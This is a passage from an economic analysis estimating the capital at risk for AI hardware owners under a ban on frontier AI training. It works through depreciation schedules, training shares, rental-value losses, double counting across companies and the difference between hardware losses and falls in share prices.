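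SoftBank's recent cancellation of orders for 13 gigawatts of gas turbines gives an idea of the cost of leaving early. The company took a $3.7 billion charge, according to seldon.report's news digest *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026). That is about $285 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of the $38 billion that a fully equipped gigawatt costs. Turbines are scarce, so the manufacturer can resell its production slots. A supplier of training hardware could not count on reselling its slots after a ban, so it would have reason to demand a larger cancellation payment.

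Even when a company cannot avoid a commitment, it loses less than the full amount because it receives something for its money. If a ban lowered the market rent for data center space by 20%, the five companies would overpay by $261 billion on their $1.3 trillion of future leases. If they paid the rent evenly over 15 years, starting after two years, the overpayment would be worth about $128 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The timing and the rate are assumptions, but reporting the whole $1.3 trillion as capital at risk would greatly overstate the loss.

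### Plans announced

Companies have said much less about spending after 2026. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a combined $1 trillion that year unless something slows the AI market. Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend another $6 trillion after 2026.

Planned purchases are not capital at risk unless they are already under contract. A ban would stop some of the others, but the companies would keep their money. Builders, chipmakers and their workers would lose business, which is a real cost but separate from any fall in the value of existing hardware.

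Spending plans can be used to estimate how much delaying a ban would add to the capital at risk. Capital spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would raise the book value of the four companies' servers by more than 60%, by the calculation below.

### From spending to capital at risk

The calculation has five steps:

1. Take each year's capital expenditure, C.
2. Keep the share s that went on servers and networking.
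3. Subtract depreciation. With straight-line depreciation over L years, hardware with an average age of a years keeps a fraction 1 − a/L of its cost.
4. Multiply by f, the share of the hardware that does training the ban would forbid.
5. Multiply by ℓ, the fraction of its value that this hardware would lose.

For each year's purchases, the capital at risk is therefore:

C × s × (1 − a/L) × f × ℓ

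The total is the sum over all purchase years with hardware still in service. The example below uses round spending figures of $250 billion, $380 billion and $730 billion and a server share of 60%. It assumes companies bought hardware evenly through each year, so the 2026 purchases are half a year old on average at the end of 2026.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Servers and networking | Book value on six-year lives | Book value on three-year lives |
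|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $150 billion | $88 billion | $25 billion |
| 2025 | $380 billion | $228 billion | $171 billion | $114 billion |
| 2026 | $730 billion | $438 billion | $402 billion | $365 billion |
| Total | $1,360 billion | $816 billion | $660 billion | $504 billion |

Halving the useful life lowers the total by only about a quarter, so the dispute over depreciation makes a small difference here. This is because more than half of the hardware, by cost, dates from 2026, and even a three-year schedule has written off only a sixth of that cost.

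The gap would widen quickly if purchases stopped. By the end of 2027, the same hardware would have a book value of $524 billion if depreciated over six years and $257 billion if depreciated over three. If the companies instead spent $1 trillion in 2027, the total book value under six-year depreciation would reach $1.074 trillion.

#### Testing the inputs

The 60% server share is reasonable but may be slightly high. Alphabet said servers and networking made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending in the previous quarter went to short-lived assets. Applying 65% to Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's cloud division, two-thirds to Microsoft and 0% to the rest of Amazon gives a combined share of 57% for the four companies. Each percentage point of server share changes the six-year book value by $11 billion.

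An error in the 2025 spending figure matters less, because using $415 billion instead of $380 billion would add $16 billion. The example also leaves out hardware from before 2024. Assuming a six-year useful life, each $100 billion of capital expenditure in 2023 would add $25 billion.

The example depreciates equipment from the day of purchase, but companies start depreciating it only when it enters service. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still in construction or assembly, mostly technical infrastructure. That was more than its capital expenditure for the previous nine months. Actual book values are therefore probably somewhat higher than the formula gives, and a ban would affect a lot of hardware that had not yet been used.

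### The share that trains, and what it would lose

The next table multiplies the $660 billion by three possible training shares. Evidence suggests that frontier R&D used 20 to 30% of the world's AI capacity in late 2025, and the share could be higher later. The last three columns apply the losses from the earlier example of 10,000 H100s: 41% for hardware free for any other use, 54% for monitored hardware, and 96% for hardware switched off with an even chance of reopening.

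| Training share | Book value of the hardware that trains | Loss if free for any other use | Loss if monitored | Loss if powered off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $66 billion | $27 billion | $36 billion | $63 billion |
| 30% | $198 billion | $81 billion | $107 billion | $190 billion |
| 50% | $330 billion | $135 billion | $178 billion | $317 billion |

The second column shows the capital at risk before accounting for any reuse. It would equal the loss only if the hardware became worthless.

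The other columns are approximate. They apply a percentage fall in income value to book value, although the H100 in the example would have earned its owner considerably more than its book value without a ban. They also use the same percentages for every training share, even though a ban that released 10% of capacity would lower rents much less than one that released 50%.

#### Losses on hardware that never trained

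The industry total includes a cost that the five steps leave out. A training cluster that moves to inference recovers part of its value, partly by taking customers from other owners. Rents then fall for all owners, including those whose chips have never trained a model.

In the H100 example, which assumes a price elasticity of 1, a 30% fall in rent lowers the value of a chip by 37%, before conversion costs. The same percentage loss on the whole $660 billion would be about $243 billion, three times the $81 billion in the table. The same calculation gives a loss of $132 billion if the elasticity is 2 and $413 billion if it is 0.5.

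The right total depends on what it is used for. A government that wanted to compensate only the owners of training clusters would start from the narrower figure. A bank regulator worried about loans to neoclouds would need the wider one, because a neocloud that served only inference customers could still default.

Both figures include servers that have little to do with AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet run large ordinary cloud businesses, and a training ban would hardly affect the value of a machine that hosts websites. If three-quarters of the $660 billion was AI hardware, the estimate for training hardware would fall from $198 billion to about $149 billion at a 30% training share, and the estimate of the wider loss would fall from $243 billion to $182 billion.

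#### Extending the total beyond four companies

The four companies' $660 billion on six-year lives implies a world total of about $900 billion if they account for about 73% of AI infrastructure spending and other owners have a similar mix of equipment. Using Epoch AI's 71% ownership share instead gives $930 billion. The results are close partly by luck, since the 71% includes Oracle and the $660 billion does not. Neoclouds also own few ordinary servers, so a larger part of their spending would be exposed.

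### A check against the number of chips

Spending totals can hide a large error, such as a wrong estimate of the share spent on servers. Epoch AI's count of chips provides a largely separate check. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running.

The stock has grown quickly since. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that would bring the total to 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would bring the total to about 53 million. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes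 the surge of 2023.

If the five largest owners still held 71% of the 52 million H100-equivalents, they would have about 37 million. Dividing the four companies' $816 billion of servers and networking by 37 million gives about $22,000 per H100-equivalent. If the $31,250 for an H100 system was a 2023 price and AI hardware has become 30% more cost-effective each year, the same capacity would have cost about $24,000 in 2024 and $14,000 in 2026.

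The $22,000 is plausible but high for a fleet bought mostly in 2026. Expensive memory explains some of the difference. Ordinary servers probably explain more, because they add to the cost but not to the chip count.

Nvidia's sales support this. Its revenue from computing products was $213 billion between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Adding three months at the more recent rate brings its worldwide total for 2024 and 2025 to about $250 billion. The four companies spent about $378 billion on servers and networking in those two years. Even if they had bought everything Nvidia sold, about a third of their money would have gone to other suppliers. That third includes spending on Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips, but also on processors, storage and other companies' networking equipment.

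This check would reveal a total that was three times too high, but not one that was 30% too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts chips when they are delivered, not when they start work, and does not subtract retired chips. Its cost figures cover only the chips, without servers or buildings, and for TPUs they reflect what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside buyer would pay.

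Inference capacity has also grown faster than raw computing power. Li estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips run AI agents far more efficiently than their rated speed suggests. After a ban, older hardware would therefore supply a smaller share of the inference market than its share of H100-equivalents, and should bear more than a proportional share of the loss.

### Counting each chip once

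The same chip can appear in several companies' reports. Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 for an H100 system, of which Nvidia receives $30,000, and rents the system to an AI company for four years at $2.75 an hour. Nvidia reports $30,000 of revenue, the cloud company reports $40,000 of capital expenditure, and the AI company has committed to pay about $96,000. Adding the three gives $166,000 for a machine that cost $40,000.

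Adding one company's hardware purchases to another's computing contracts can count the same hardware twice. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. An estimate that added xAI's purchases to Anthropic's contracts would count Colossus 1 twice. Much of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of signed revenue is money that other companies have promised to pay to use its hardware, so adding the backlog to Alphabet's purchases would create the same problem.

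Capital in joint ventures is easier to miss. Meta owns 20% of the ventures building data centers for it in Louisiana and Texas, at an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the sites once they open. Meta's investment, the ventures' construction spending and Meta's future rent all relate to the same buildings. In Louisiana, Meta initially committed to only four years of rent, about $12.3 billion, with options to extend to 20 years, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). The total in Meta's accounts therefore excludes rent for the years it has not yet agreed to, although it has guaranteed bondholders against some losses if it leaves.

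Widely quoted totals can also count some money more than once. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies: the five in Bloomberg's tally plus Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX. When Alphabet orders chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom orders parts to make them, the total includes both orders. Adding the Journal's total to Bloomberg's would count most of the money again.

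To avoid counting the same chip twice, a valuer can assign each chip to its legal owner and ignore every other company's claim on it. A separate list can show who would bear the loss. The owner of Colossus 1 might lose nothing for years if Anthropic had to keep paying rent, but Anthropic would then be paying more for the hardware than it earned from it. Guarantees belong only on the second list, because they move a loss from one company to another without changing its size.

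### Published estimates and share prices

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a training halt would cost the owners of AI hardware. The closest figure is for a different event. Gartner (2026) warned in October that AI providers could face write-downs on more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they kept investing at their present rate.

That is about half of the roughly $7 trillion that Gartner expects them to spend from 2026 onward. Hong (2026) explains in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. The $4.9 trillion shortfall is missing revenue, part of which would have been profit, so it is not a forecast of write-downs either.

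Gartner's estimate is a poor proxy for the cost of a ban, because companies have not yet spent most of the money and a ban might prevent them from spending it. If Gartner is right about weak revenue, a ban in 2027 could reduce investors' hardware losses in 2030.

The warning matters for the "before" value in a before-and-after valuation. If much of the hardware will never earn back its cost, it is already worth less than its book value, and a ban could destroy only the remaining value. An owner who claimed the full book value would be seeking compensation for losses from a bad investment as well as from the ban.

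#### Market value can fall without any change in the hardware

News reports of a ban would probably lead with the fall in technology shares, which could be far larger than the loss on hardware. On October 29, 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after disappointing results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The company lost about $500 billion of market value, equal to three-quarters of the estimated book value of all four companies' servers. Its chips could still do the same work, but investors had become less confident about its future profits, partly because its search business was growing more slowly.

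A share price reflects expected profits from everything a company does, including products it has not yet built. A ban would lower some of those expectations, and the resulting fall in the share price would already include the loss on existing hardware. Adding that loss to the fall in market value would count it twice.

A ban might even raise the four companies' share prices. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. A ban that applied equally to all four would let each spend less without falling behind the others, and some investors might value the saved cash more than the lost training.

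A neocloud's share price would follow the value of its hardware more closely, but debt would magnify the changes. If a company had $100 billion of accelerators and $80 billion of loans, a 10% fall in the accelerators' value would halve shareholders' equity.
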